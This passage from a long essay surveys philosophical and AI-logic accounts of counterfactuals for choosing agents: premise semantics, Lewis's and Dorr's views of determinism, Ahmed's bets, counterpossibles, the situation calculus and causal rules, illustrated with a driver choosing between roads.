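Premise semantics turns Goodman's idea into a procedure. Matthew Ginsberg brought related ideas into artificial intelligence, and Angelika Kratzer and Frank Veltman developed them in the study of language. To evaluate "if P were so, Q would be so", we add P to a list of premises and remove old premises until the contradiction is gone, taking out no more than necessary. This leaves a maximal consistent set, meaning that putting back any removed premise would bring back a contradiction. There may be several such sets. Zhang (2019) sets out Kratzer's rule in *Interventions in Premise Semantics*. For a finite list of premises, the rule counts the counterfactual as true if Q follows from every such set.

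On a wet day, the driver has three premises:

- W = 1
- A = W
- Y = 10 − 6W(1 − A) − 2A

Now suppose that it takes the direct road, A = 0. The first two premises imply A = 1, so one of them has to go, and there are two ways to do it:

| Premise dropped | What then follows about the road | Payoff of the direct road |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | It is dry | 10 |
| A = W | It is wet | 4 |

If we drop W = 1, we keep the driver's habit and infer that the road must have been dry, which is backtracking. If we instead drop A = W, the road is still wet and the driver breaks the habit. This gives the same answer as do(A=0), because an intervention is one rule for choosing what to drop. It removes the equation for the variable whose value we are supposing and keeps everything else.

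Kratzer's general rule doesn't determine which axiom to give up. The payoff is 10 in one set and 4 in the other, so the rule implies only that it would be 10 or 4, and neither "it would be 10" nor "it would be 4" is true. The detour's payoff is 8, which lies between them, so the driver still doesn't know what to do.

The answer also depends on how we write the list of premises. If the driver adds the true premise Y = 8, there are four maximal consistent sets, because each of the original two can keep either the payoff equation or Y = 8. In two of the four, the direct road has a payoff of 8 only because the detour did.

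Veltman's version prevents this by keeping only facts that don't depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a man called Jones, who always wears his hat when it rains and otherwise wears it at random. It is raining, so he has his hat on. Veltman treats the rule about rain as a law that holds whatever we suppose about the weather. He then looks for the smallest set of facts from which, given the laws, the others follow. "Jones is wearing his hat" follows from "It is raining", so when we retract the fact that it is raining, we also retract the fact that he is wearing his hat. We therefore can't conclude that he would be wearing it if it weren't raining.

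On the road, this procedure removes the stray 8, which follows from the other facts and the payoff equation. It also gives a single answer, which depends on whether the driver's habit counts as a law. If it does, the procedure keeps the habit and retracts the axiom that the road is wet, and the payoff is 10. If the habit is only something the driver happens to do, the procedure keeps the wet road, and the payoff is 4. Whoever writes the axioms therefore determines the answer by choosing which of them to call laws.

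Santorio (2014), in *Filtering Semantics for Counterfactuals*, supplies the missing information by pairing each premise with the question it answers. For example, "A = W" answers the question of which road the driver takes, but not whether the road is wet. A supposition about the driver's road then removes, or "filters out", the premise that answers the question of which road the driver takes. Santorio presents this as the counterpart, within premise semantics, of an intervention in Pearl's sense.

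The pairing is needed because the sentence A = W is equivalent to W = A, whereas the structural equation A := W also records that the road's condition determines the action. This information cannot be deduced from the sentence, so a theory that contains only the sentence lacks it.

In Santorio's own example, Andy is in love with Charlie, Charlie with Billy, and Billy with Andy. Each will go to a party exactly when the person they love is there and their own admirer isn't. Nobody goes. If Andy were at the party, Billy would be there too, and Charlie would stay away. (The three lamps in Halpern's counterexample have the same structure.)

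If the premises are just the three rules, supposing that Andy is there leaves two maximal consistent sets. One drops the rule about Andy, so Billy comes and Charlie doesn't. The other drops the rule about Charlie and keeps the rule that Andy goes only if Charlie does, so Charlie comes and Billy doesn't. Under Kratzer's rule, a conclusion must follow from both sets, so we can't conclude that Billy would be there. Filtering drops the rule about Andy and gives the expected answer that Billy would be there.

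### Why a chooser should drop that premise

We still need a reason to prefer the intervention. Ordinary language doesn't provide one, because it allows different choices about what to keep fixed on different occasions. In an example from *Counterfactuals and Abduction* (Cumming and Winans, 2021), the year is 2020 and Alma is turning 40. We can say that if she had been born in 2000, she would be turning 20, or that if she had been born in 2000, it would now be 2040. Both answers are acceptable, though incompatible, because the first keeps the current year fixed and the second keeps Alma's age fixed. Cumming and Winans suggest that there may be no absolute truth about what would have been the case.

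Huber (2023), in *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, similarly treats interventionist and backtracking counterfactuals as having the same truth conditions and differing only in what we hold fixed. For a backtracking counterfactual, we hold the causal structure fixed, and for an interventionist one we also hold fixed whatever is causally upstream of the supposition.

The word "would" restricts the reasoning behind a conditional, though this may not settle which axiom is given up. Suppose we see that everyone at a bus stop is wearing a hat. We can then say "if Pennie is at that bus stop, she is wearing a hat", but this evidence alone doesn't let us say "if Pennie were at that bus stop, she would be wearing a hat". For that we would need to know, for instance, that Pennie always puts on a hat to go out. Cumming and Winans argue that "would", like "will", excludes reasoning from a fact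 to something that explains it. If Pennie is at the stop, her hat helps explain why everyone there is wearing one.

But their restriction is weaker than an intervention. It allows reasoning from an effect back to its cause, as long as the reasoning then goes forward to a different effect. A woman who smells smoke may infer that her neighbours are having a barbecue, and from the barbecue that they "will be drunk". The argument "The driver is on the direct road, so the road is dry, so the trip is pleasant" has the same structure. The backtracking answer of 10 is therefore acceptable in English.

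The reason for giving up one axiom rather than another has to come from what the conditional is used for. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines two people on top of a tall building with no safety net. One says that the other would die if he jumped. The other replies that he has no death wish, so there would be a net if he jumped. Both remarks can be true, because the first holds fixed that there is no net and the second holds fixed that he wants to live. But someone deciding whether to jump should rely on the first.

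Suppose the driver uses the backtracking value on a wet day. It compares 10 with 8, takes the direct road, and gets 4 instead of the 10 it expected. If it uses the interventional value, it compares 4 with 8, takes the detour, and gets the 8 it expected. Taking the direct road on a wet day makes A = W false but leaves W = 1 true, so the driver should drop the premise A = W.

That rule still contains the word "would", so it doesn't escape Goodman's circle. A causal model deals with the circle by taking some counterfactuals as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward read structural equations as basic counterfactual claims, from which one can work out the rest. This seems acceptable for roads, because nobody seriously doubts that a wet road stays wet when a car turns onto it, and anyone who did could test it.

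### When the laws and the past determine the action

The rule is harder to apply when the choice seems unable to affect any of the premises. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the initial conditions of the universe together entail everything that happens. An agent is going to choose a and wonders what would happen if it chose b. To suppose that it chooses b, it can't keep both the laws and the initial conditions, because together they entail that it chooses a. But its choice doesn't seem able to break a law of nature or change the beginning of the universe.

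Gallow presents this as a conflict between four claims, each of which is plausible:

1. If you hadn't chosen a, no law of nature would have been violated.
2. If you hadn't chosen a, the initial conditions would have been the same.
3. Something that is true would have been false if you hadn't chosen a.
4. If two things would have been the case, then anything that they together necessitate would also have been the case.

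By the first two claims, the laws and the initial conditions would still have held. Together they necessitate every truth about the world, so by the fourth claim every truth would still have held, including that you chose a, which contradicts the third claim. Giving up the third claim would not help a decision maker, because then nothing would depend on the choice and all options would have the same value.

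David Lewis gives up the first claim. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, how similar a world is to ours depends first on avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, second on matching our world exactly over as large a region as possible, and third on avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The most similar world in which you choose b therefore has the same history as ours until shortly before the choice. A small miracle then makes you choose b, and everything afterwards follows the laws.

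Lewis's ranking suits someone making a choice in most cases, since it keeps nearly all of the past as it was, but it sometimes keeps too little of what happens after the choice. For example, if you decline to bet on heads and the coin then comes up heads, it seems true that you would have won if you had bet. Lewis's ranking gives little weight to the coin's result, because the coin landed after the choice. A causal model keeps the result, because betting doesn't influence the coin.

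Cian Dorr gives up the second claim. In his view, the laws hold without exception in the world where you choose b, but the past differs slightly at a microscopic level, all the way back to the initial conditions. Gallow finds both views hard to accept, since they imply that if you had decided not to read a certain article, either a law of physics would have been broken (Lewis) or the universe would have started differently (Dorr).

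For most choices, it makes no practical difference whether Lewis or Dorr is right. The road is wet and taking the direct road has a payoff of 4 both in Lewis's world, where a tiny miracle puts the driver on it, and in Dorr's, where some particles were in slightly different places long ago. The two views lead to different choices only if the payoffs depend on the laws or the distant past.

### Ahmed's bets

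Arif Ahmed constructed decisions in which they do. In Gallow's version, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there is never a miracle, meaning a violation of those laws. You must take one of two bets:

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a seems the obvious choice. In Gibbard and Harper's version of causal decision theory, the value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the outcome would follow if you performed the act. Suppose Lewis is right about the conditionals, and let p be your probability of taking bet a.

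If you take a, there is no miracle and you get $10. Taking b instead would have required a miracle, so b would have paid $11. If you take b, there is again no miracle and you get $1, but taking a would have required a miracle, so a would have paid nothing. The values, in dollars, are therefore

- U(a) = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- U(b) = 11p + 1(1 − p) = 10p + 1

Bet b comes out a dollar ahead whatever p is. You take it and get $1. You knew in advance that you would, and that everyone who takes bet a gets $10.

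Dorr's view gives the right answer here, because it implies that neither bet would involve a miracle. But it fails in a similar case, where you are certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c and the same payoffs depend on whether they were. On Dorr's view, whichever bet you take, the initial conditions would have been different if you had taken the other. The calculation is therefore the same as before, and b again comes out a dollar ahead.

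If both bets have positive probability, conditioning on either one leaves you as certain of the laws and the past as before, so the expected value is $10 for a and $1 for b. This makes the bets awkward for causal decision theorists. They usually fault conditioning for treating an action as evidence about things it can't influence, but here the causal calculation lets the choice of a bet bear on the laws of nature.

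Some causal decision theorists have responded by changing the theory, while James Joyce has argued that these aren't genuine decisions. Dorr thinks the situations are too outlandish for us to trust our judgements about them. He also points out that much depends on how the bet describes the initial conditions. If the bet is that they are "what they actually are", a pays $10 and b pays at most $1 in every possibility, so a is better on any view. The objection requires someone who is sure of the initial conditions under a description that could have been false.

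The objection that the bet is outlandish is reasonable for people, who are never certain of the exact laws or of the state of the early universe. It is weaker for a program that has its own source code among its axioms, because the program could face a bet with the same payoffs on whether its code is the text it has read. If it imagines taking b by supposing that its code was different, it will expect b to pay $11 but will get $1.

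### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow keeps the first two claims and gives up the fourth. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, and his model of the bet on a miracle has variables for which bet you take, whether there is a miracle, and how much you win. Setting the bet to b leaves "no miracle" in place, so b would have paid $1. A similar model for the bet on the past keeps the initial conditions in place. Causal decision theory then recommends a in both cases.

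Gallow stresses that writing down a model doesn't make it correct. One could write a model in which cutting his toenails decides a presidential election. So he needs a test for causal influence. Roughly, one variable influences another if its value determines the other's value in all worlds not too different from ours, and if changing the first can change the second.

He then shows that your choice fails this test for miracles on both Lewis's and Dorr's accounts of the nearby worlds. On Lewis's account, nearby worlds can contain small miracles. You take bet a in the actual world, where there is no miracle, and also in nearby worlds where a miracle makes you take it in a slightly different manner, so taking a doesn't settle whether there is a miracle. On Dorr's account, no nearby world contains a miracle, whatever you choose, so your choice makes no difference to whether there is one. A matching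 argument shows that your choice doesn't influence the initial conditions.

The argument about Lewis's worlds requires us to look beyond the actual world even when we suppose something that is true. Gallow defends this with a historical example. If Jesus had not been born, the Defenestration of Prague, in which Bohemian Protestants threw Catholic officials out of a window, would not have happened. But it would be wrong to say that his birth settled that the Defenestration would happen. If he had been born with a birthmark, the next sixteen centuries might have gone quite differently. We can see this only by considering several ways he could have been born.

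No correct model of this kind contains the choice, the laws and the initial conditions together. The variables in such a model must be able to vary independently, but the laws and the initial conditions together fix the choice. The theory therefore avoids the fourth claim, because it does not determine whether "if you had taken b, the laws would have held and the initial conditions would have been the same" is true.

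This gap matters for a third bet, with the same payoffs, on whether the laws hold and the initial conditions were c. Gallow thinks it unclear which bet you should take, and says that causal decision theory is unclear for the same reason. He offers an argument that the combination could be under your control even though neither part is. If there is a coin that you could flip but don't, you can't make it land heads and you can't make it land tails, but you can make it land one way or the other by flipping it.

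The example shows that control over a combination is possible. But the third bet still feels much like the other two, because you are still certain that a pays $10 and b pays $1. The third bet is also the closest to the position of a proof-based agent. The agent's axioms include both its program and its input, which together entail what it does. An account that covers the program and the input separately, but not together, gives the agent no value for the action it won't take.

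### Antecedents that no change of fact can make true

In all these cases, we give up something that could have been otherwise, whether the weather, a law, or the early universe. But if the text of A() makes it return 5, the same program returns 10 in no possible world, so a conditional that starts "if A() returned 10" is a counterlogical. Philosophers use the broader term "counterpossible" for a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible for any reason, such as "if whales were fish".

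In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson defends the standard view that all counterpossibles are true. One of his arguments starts from the premise that a counterfactual's truth should depend only on how its consequent fares in the worlds where its antecedent holds. An impossible antecedent holds in no worlds, so the consequent can't make a difference, and all counterfactuals with that antecedent have the same truth value. One of them is "if P were so, P would be so", which is surely true, so they are all true.

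Many philosophers reply with examples. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It sounds false to say that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if he had secretly succeeded, and true to say that they wouldn't have cared. Williamson accepts both statements as true and blames the contrary impression on a fallible heuristic, our habit of treating "if P, Q" and "if P, not Q" as excluding each other. The heuristic works whenever P is possible, but we also apply it when P is impossible.

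He also denies that his view makes counterpossibles uninformative. Suppose someone wonders whether Plato and Socrates were the same person, and a trusted source says that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. The listener can conclude that Plato and Socrates couldn't have been the same person.

An agent that can prove which action it will take could learn from counterpossibles in the same way, but only what it has already proved. On Williamson's view, "if A() returned 10, the payoff would be 10" and "if A() returned 10, the payoff would be 0" are both true. The agent can infer from them that A() doesn't return 10. It still can't predict the payoff of taking the 10-dollar bill, so replacing the material conditional with a counterfactual hasn't helped.

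Someone who accepts Williamson's view can advise the agent to suppose "this machine outputs 10" instead. The machine could have run a different program or broken down, so this describes a possible event, and conditionals that start with it can be false. But the supposition gives up the premise that this machine runs this program, so it leaves a copy's move unchanged.

The alternative is to add impossible worlds, where impossible things happen. Daniel Nolan, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, and Boris Kment have defended versions of this. In the nearest impossible world where Hobbes squares the circle, the children are presumably as indifferent as they actually were, so the claim that they would have cared is false. Some philosophers of mathematics also need some conditionals with impossible antecedents to be false. They believe that numbers don't exist and couldn't have existed, but they want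 to use mathematics as a fiction, by working out what would be true of the physical world if there were numbers and the physical world were just as it is. If every conditional with that antecedent is true, they can't learn anything about the physical world from the truth of one.

The agent needs "if A() returned 10, the payoff would be 0" to be false. Impossible worlds allow this, but they don't determine which of these conditionals are false. There is an impossible world where A() returns 10 and the payoff is 10, and another where A() returns 10 and the payoff is 0. We would like to call the first closer because it is consistent with the text of the world's program. That is a judgement about which truths to keep, and people disagree about it in harder cases.

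The game against a copy shows this with the same structure as the wet road. Suppose both programs in fact defect, and the agent A() asks what would happen if it cooperated. It has the premises that B() defects and that A() = B(). It must drop one:

| Premise dropped | What B() does | Payoff of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| B() defects | Cooperates | 2 |
| A() = B() | Defects | 0 |

Defecting yields 1, so the agent's decision depends entirely on which premise it drops. In the driving example, the driver could tell which premise its choice would falsify, because turning onto a wet road doesn't dry it. Here both premises are theorems about programs, so neither can be false, and no experiment can show which would fail if A() returned something else. Those who think it is rational to defect against a copy drop A() = B(). Soares and Fallenstein think defecting is a mistake, so they need a rule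 that keeps that premise.

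## Axioms in which the action is an argument

In the earlier examples, the premises that contradicted an agent's action all described a single course of events. "A()=10" is a claim about what happens, so a theory that contains the agent's program can refute it. Axioms can also describe many courses of events. If each action leads to a separately named situation, the outcomes of two alternative actions are facts about different situations, and a theory can prove both without contradiction.

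The situation calculus is a logical language built on this idea. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that looks for a strategy it can prove will achieve its goal, then carries it out. Such a program is a proof-based agent, described four decades before Slepnev's. They also described a simpler "Missouri program", named for the state's motto, "Show me". It checks proofs that an experimenter gives it, instead of searching for its own, and acts on the valid ones. Its design is much the same as that of the agent that received its proofs from a biased searcher, but its axioms are about different things.

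### One situation for each action

A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the axioms give only some facts about it. A fluent is a property or quantity that can differ between situations, such as whether it is raining in a certain place.

Situations don't have to occur. In one of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, Mr. Smith is going to turn down a $250 offer for his car. The situation that would result from selling it isn't completely defined. For example, nothing determines Smith's mood or how quickly he would get back to his office. But enough is determined for him to decide against selling.

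McCarthy and Hayes write result(p, σ, s) for the situation that results when person p carries out strategy σ in situation s. Later authors, following the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, usually write do(a, s) for the situation that results from action a in situation s. The expression do(a, s) names a situation, as "the mother of Ann" names a person. It differs from Pearl's do(X=x), which is an operation on a model.

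Under one of their axioms, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key. This holds even if the person will never use the key.

### A cup and a dish

Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, use a small domain with two kinds of action, picking something up and dropping it. We can call its two objects a cup and a dish. Reiter's successor-state axioms give, for each fluent, the exact conditions under which it holds after an action. In his notation, the domain has these two:

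- Holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(x), or both Holding(x, s) and a ≠ drop(x)
- Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = drop(x), or Broken(x, s)

After an action, the agent is holding an object if it has just picked the object up, or if it was already holding the object and didn't drop it. An object is broken if the agent has just dropped it or it was already broken.

In the initial situation S0, the agent is holding nothing and nothing is broken. The agent picks up the cup, which leads to S1 = do(pickup(cup), S0). The two axioms imply that in S1 the agent is holding the cup and the cup is intact. It now considers dropping the cup or picking up the dish as well.

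To find out what dropping the cup leads to, we put a = drop(cup) and s = S1 into the axiom for Broken:

Broken(cup, do(drop(cup), S1)) ↔ drop(cup) = drop(cup), or Broken(cup, S1)

The equation on the right is true, so the cup is broken. For picking up the dish, the same axiom gives:

Broken(cup, do(pickup(dish), S1)) ↔ pickup(dish) = drop(cup), or Broken(cup, S1)

A standard further axiom is that different names stand for different actions, so the equation is false. The cup wasn't broken in S1 either, so it is still intact. We can work out the other fluents in the same way:

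| | After dropping the cup | After picking up the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cup broken? | yes | no |
| Is the agent holding the cup? | no | yes |
| Is the agent holding the dish? | no | yes |

The theory proves every entry in this table. The columns don't contradict each other, because they describe different situations. The entries aren't vacuous either. In "Broken(cup, do(drop(cup), S1))", the action is part of the name of a situation, so there is no antecedent that could turn out to be false. If the theory is consistent, it can't also prove that the cup survives the drop.

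### Adding what the agent will do

These axioms don't specify which action the agent takes in S1, and the language would have to be extended to express this. They describe a tree with S0 at the root and a branch for every action in every situation. They don't single out any path through the tree, so they can't imply that the agent doesn't take a particular action.

An embedded agent may know its own program, however, and then it should be able to record what it will do. Pinto and Reiter (1995), in *Reasoning about time in the situation calculus*, add a separate predicate for the actual course of events, which marks one path through the tree. It obeys three axioms:

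- S0 is actual.
- If do(a, s) is actual, then s is actual and a is possible in s.
- If do(a, s) and do(b, s) are both actual, then a = b.

To record that the agent picks up the dish, we add "do(pickup(dish), S1) is actual". The theory then proves that do(drop(cup), S1) is not actual, so it also proves "if do(drop(cup), S1) is actual, the cup turns to gold". This material conditional is as worthless as the earlier ones, but the agent doesn't need it. The agent needs to know whether the cup is broken in do(drop(cup), S1), and the theory still proves that it is, because the successor-state axioms apply to every situation in the tree, actual or not.

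We can write the five-and-ten problem in this way too. The world's program becomes two axioms:

- payoff(do(take5, S0)) = 5
- payoff(do(take10, S0)) = 10

The agent's program becomes an axiom that do(take5, S0) is actual if the agent finds a proof that taking the 5 has the higher payoff, and that do(take10, S0) is actual otherwise. The argument from Löb's theorem relied on inferring "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" from "the agent doesn't take the 10". The corresponding inference here, from "do(take10, S0) is not actual" to "payoff(do(take10, S0)) = 0", is invalid. If the theory is consistent, the agent finds no proof that the 5 has the higher payoff, so it takes the 10.

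The protection depends on keeping the agent's choices out of the other axioms. The calculus also has precondition axioms, which state when an action is possible. In the domain of the cup and the dish, dropping something is possible exactly when the agent is holding it. If somebody knows that the agent is careful and writes that dropping the cup is impossible in S1, they record a choice as an inability. Some versions of the calculus give an action's effects only when the action is possible. In those versions, the theory no longer determines what dropping the cup leads to, and "if dropping the cup is possible, then dropping it turns it to gold" is vacuously true.

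Even with the axioms kept apart, it isn't always clear what situation do(a, s) should refer to when the agent would never do a. McCarthy and Hayes imagine asking someone how he would feel tonight if he challenged a certain man to a duel tomorrow morning and the man accepted. He might reply that he can't imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. The case where the words popped out of his mouth as though someone else controlled his voice would differ from the case where a drug had made him belligerent. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that, for an action that won't occur, the resulting situation is defined only within certain representations and not in the world itself. They call this "a blemish" on their formalism.

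The flaw doesn't matter for a driver on a wet day. The road is wet in s, and no axiom implies that it dries when a car turns onto it, so the direct road has a payoff of 4 in do(direct, s), just as it does under intervention. Backtracking doesn't arise, because s is the same for both actions.

### What a component can do

McCarthy and Hayes also asked how a program that weighs several actions can have alternatives if it is a deterministic machine. They answer by modeling the world as a system of components that send signals to one another at each tick of a clock. To find out what a component can do, we disconnect its output lines and supply signals from outside instead. The component can bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would lead to it.

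Their example has three components, all starting in state 0. Component 2 is a counter that, at each tick, adds the signal from component 1 and twice the signal from component 3. Component 1 sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick, and component 3 always sends 0. The counter therefore goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never shows 1.

- Component 1 can make it show 1. If we disconnect component 1 and send a 1 at the first tick, the counter goes from 0 to 1.
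- Component 3 can't. Whatever we send in its place, the first signal from component 1 takes the counter to at least 2.

Disconnecting a line and supplying a signal in its place amounts to an intervention on that signal. McCarthy and Hayes also use this method to evaluate counterfactuals such as "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit". They imagine disconnecting the nerves where they leave the speaker's head, supplying the signals for striking the match, and checking whether it lights. They thought a program would need such sentences to learn from its mistakes.

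They justify treating every output as open by pointing out that the program hasn't yet computed what it will do. But the definition doesn't depend on this. We can disconnect component 1 even though we know exactly what it would have sent.

A component "can" achieve a result if at least one sequence of signals from it would work. An intervention gives the result of a particular setting, which an agent needs in order to compare actions. "Can" is also ambiguous when the system has outside inputs. Under one definition, a fixed sequence of signals must work whatever the inputs are. Under another, it is enough that some device in the component's place would succeed by reacting to its inputs. In the road example, no fixed action gets the better of the two payoffs in every kind of weather, but a driver that looks at the road first always gets it. McCarthy and Hayes didn't know which definition was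 preferable.

What a person can do also depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some motion of the joints would take him over it. If we cut where nerve impulses reach the muscles, he can't jump over a building, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned, because the right impulses would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. If we cut there, he can't call the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it, although he could dial those digits if somebody read them out. They thought several of these notions of "can" were useful and no single one was best. For a choosing agent, the last cut is the safest, because it includes only what the agent could bring about by deciding to.

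A different way of dividing the world into components could give different answers. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who divides a room full of people into two components, all the heads and all the bodies. They reply that a person's head interacts much more closely with his own body than with other heads. They also use a rough count of the possible systems to argue that very few can be split into parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so a system with one such division is unlikely to have a second. They conclude that the usual division into people and things probably has an objective, preferred status.

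### Translating between the two traditions

Hopkins and Pearl, in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, embed causal models in the language of situations. A structural causal model consists only of variables and their values, so it can't express a general rule about all rocks or all riflemen, and it doesn't distinguish an event from a lasting condition. In one of their examples, a man blows out a candle that has five minutes of wax left, but he doesn't cause the room to be dark an hour later. In another story, a man sets an alarm clock that his wife would otherwise have set, and he does cause the alarm to go off. The two stories have structural models of the same form. In the situation calculus, the candle's going out is an action and its burning is a fluent, so a definition of causation can treat the stories differently.

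Their main example is a firing squad. A captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. By the precondition axioms, a rifleman can shoot once he has seen a signal, and the prisoner can die once somebody has shot him. These axioms allow the events but don't imply that any of them happens. Hopkins and Pearl therefore add an ordered list of candidate events: the signal, the first rifleman's shot, the second rifleman's shot, and the death. To find out what happens, we go through the list, perform each event that is possible when we get to it, and skip the rest.

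To evaluate a counterfactual, we cross some events off the list and force others to happen regardless of their preconditions. Suppose the captain hadn't signalled but the second rifleman had shot anyway:

1. We cross off the signal.
2. The first rifleman hasn't seen a signal, so we skip his shot.
3. We force the second rifleman's shot.
4. Somebody has now shot the prisoner, so the death is possible and the prisoner dies.

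Batusov (2019), in *Logical Foundations for AC*, objects that this translation carries out interventions by ignoring precondition axioms. The objection seems right. A rifleman who hasn't seen a signal is able to shoot, but he doesn't. The translation expresses this behaviour as a precondition, where a causal model would use an equation, so overriding the precondition is like replacing the equation. But if the axioms also required a rifleman to have a loaded rifle, forcing the shot would override that too. An agent that evaluated its options in this way could conclude that it can perform actions that it can't. It would also have to list all of its options in advance, because the method can only force or cross off events already on the list.

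Alexander Bochman and Vladimir Lifschitz translated causal models into a logic of causal rules in 2015, and Bochman (2018), in *On Laws and Counterfactuals in Causal Reasoning*, builds on their translation. A rule A ⇒ B means "A causes B". For variables that are either true or false, every equation becomes two rules. If U stands for wet weather, W for a wet road and A for taking the detour, the driver's rules are:

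- U ⇒ W and not-U ⇒ not-W
- W ⇒ A and not-W ⇒ not-A
- U ⇒ U and not-U ⇒ not-U

The last line means that the weather doesn't need a cause within the model. A world fits the rules if the things true in it are exactly the things the rules cause in it. Two worlds fit, one in which U, W and A are all true and one in which all three are false. These are the solutions of the original equations.

To suppose that the driver takes the direct road, we delete W ⇒ A, the only rule that can make A true, and add a rule that makes A false unconditionally. On a wet day, U and W are still true, but A is now false. We can't infer not-W from not-A, because causal rules, unlike material conditionals, don't imply their contrapositives.

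Causal rules therefore carry the direction of influence that premise semantics couldn't get from the sentence "A = W", so this is a limitation of ordinary sentences, not of everything we might call an axiom. To evaluate a counterfactual, Bochman makes the deletion, converts the resulting rules into sentences such as "A is true exactly if W is true", and uses ordinary proof to check what follows from them. The deletion has to come first because the sentences don't record the direction of the rules.

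Bochman also shows that two different sets of rules can support the same counterfactuals but different claims about what caused a known event. He concludes that causal rules are more basic than counterfactuals. An agent choosing an action could use either set, since it only needs the counterfactuals.

Most recent work in this area is about the causes of known events. In *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, Batusov and Soutchanski reason backwards from an outcome to find the actions in a history that caused it. Liu and Belle instead ask whether the outcome would have occurred without those actions. They remove an initial stretch of the history, skip any later action that has become impossible, and check whether the outcome still occurs.

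Suppose the agent picks up the cup, drops it, and picks up the dish. Liu and Belle's definition identifies the first two actions as the cause of the broken cup, because without them the agent would only pick up the dish and the cup would stay intact. But suppose the agent picks up the cup and then the dish, and we ask why it is holding at least one of them. Picking up the cup seems to be enough of an explanation, but the definition counts both actions together as the cause, because without the first the agent would still be holding the dish. Liu and Belle acknowledge this as a limitation. It resembles the difficulty with Suzy and Billy's rocks, and it doesn't affect an agent choosing what to do, because everyone agrees on what the agent would be holding after each sequence of actions.

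### Partial knowledge

Each tradition can express much of the other, so the choice between axioms and models depends partly on how much the agent knows. In *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, Moore argues that logic is indispensable when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose three blocks stand in a row. The first is green, the third is blue, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. We can still infer that a green block is next to one that isn't green, because if the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it isn't, it is next to the first.

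There is a green block next to one that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it stands next to the blue one. If it isn't, the green first block stands next to it. We therefore know that such a pair exists without knowing which pair it is. If we knew all the colours, we could read the answer off the description without any reasoning. A set of sentences can express that one of two things is true, that something has a property, or that two descriptions may fit the same object, and leave everything else open. Moore knew of no system that could do this without being based on logic.

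His medical example is closer to a decision. A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may not need to find out, because the treatment is the same for both or only one is treatable. The doctor can then choose an action by reasoning only from the fact that the patient has one or the other.

The axioms often don't determine a single value for each action. A driver that knows only that the road is either wet or dry can prove that the direct road's value is 10 or 4, so it has no single number to compare with the detour's 8.

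Someone who prefers models can represent this ignorance by keeping one model for each possibility. For the blocks, two are enough, and checking both amounts to Moore's reasoning by cases. But the number doubles with each additional yes-or-no unknown, so twenty unknowns require 1,048,576 models. Assigning a probability to each model gives every action a single value, such as the 8.2 for the direct road when the chance of a wet road is 30%. It also lets the agent estimate that value from a few thousand models drawn at random.

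McCarthy and Hayes objected to attaching probabilities to every sentence. They didn't see how to do it for sentences with "all" or "some" in a way that matches how convinced people are, and people don't ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers. The second point is fair, but an agent that has to choose still acts as though the probability were in some range. If p is the probability that the road is wet, the direct road is worth 10 − 6p, which is more than 8 only if p is below one third. A driver that wants the highest average payoff and takes the direct road is acting as though p were at most one third, even if it has never assigned p a number.

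Axioms, like causal models, can be combined with probabilities. Hopkins and Pearl put a probability distribution over the axioms that describe the initial situation, for instance over whether the captain wants to signal, and leave the axioms about the effects of actions unchanged.

### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes found an unexpected problem with effect axioms. In their example, one person looks up another's number in the telephone book, dials it, and gets into conversation. Their first premises didn't imply that the conversation would take place, because they didn't imply that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person would still be at home. They had to add both as premises.

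With n actions and m fluents, a theory may need up to m × n statements about what doesn't change. For 100 actions and 50 fluents, that is 5,000 statements, most of them as trivial as "looking up a number doesn't make your telephone disappear". This is the frame problem. One remedy McCarthy and Hayes suggested was to list what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same.

Reiter's successor-state axioms do something similar within ordinary logic. Each fluent has one axiom, which lists everything that can change it, so 50 axioms replace the 5,000 statements. This lets the theory prove that the cup survives when the agent picks up the dish. But the list has to be complete. If slamming the door can knock the cup off a shelf and break it, and the axiom for Broken omits this, the axiom falsely implies that slamming the door leaves the cup intact.

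A structural causal model carries the same risk. The person who writes it doesn't have to state that driving on a wet road leaves it wet, because this follows if the action doesn't appear in the equation for the road. If the equation leaves out a real influence, the forecast is wrong. The model's advantage is that the convention is built in, whereas someone who writes effect axioms in plain logic has to add it.

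Listing everything that could go wrong with an action is harder. A phone call can fail because the page with the number is missing, the caller is blind, the telephone company printed the wrong number, or the other person has suddenly been taken ill. McCarthy and Hayes could think of as many further difficulties as they wished, so excluding each one with a separate condition was impractical. They tentatively proposed adding operators for "normally" and "probably" to the logic. In a causal model, one background variable can represent whether any of these difficulties occurs. If 2% of calls fail, the agent can assign this a probability of 0.02 without listing the reasons.

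### Proving and evaluating

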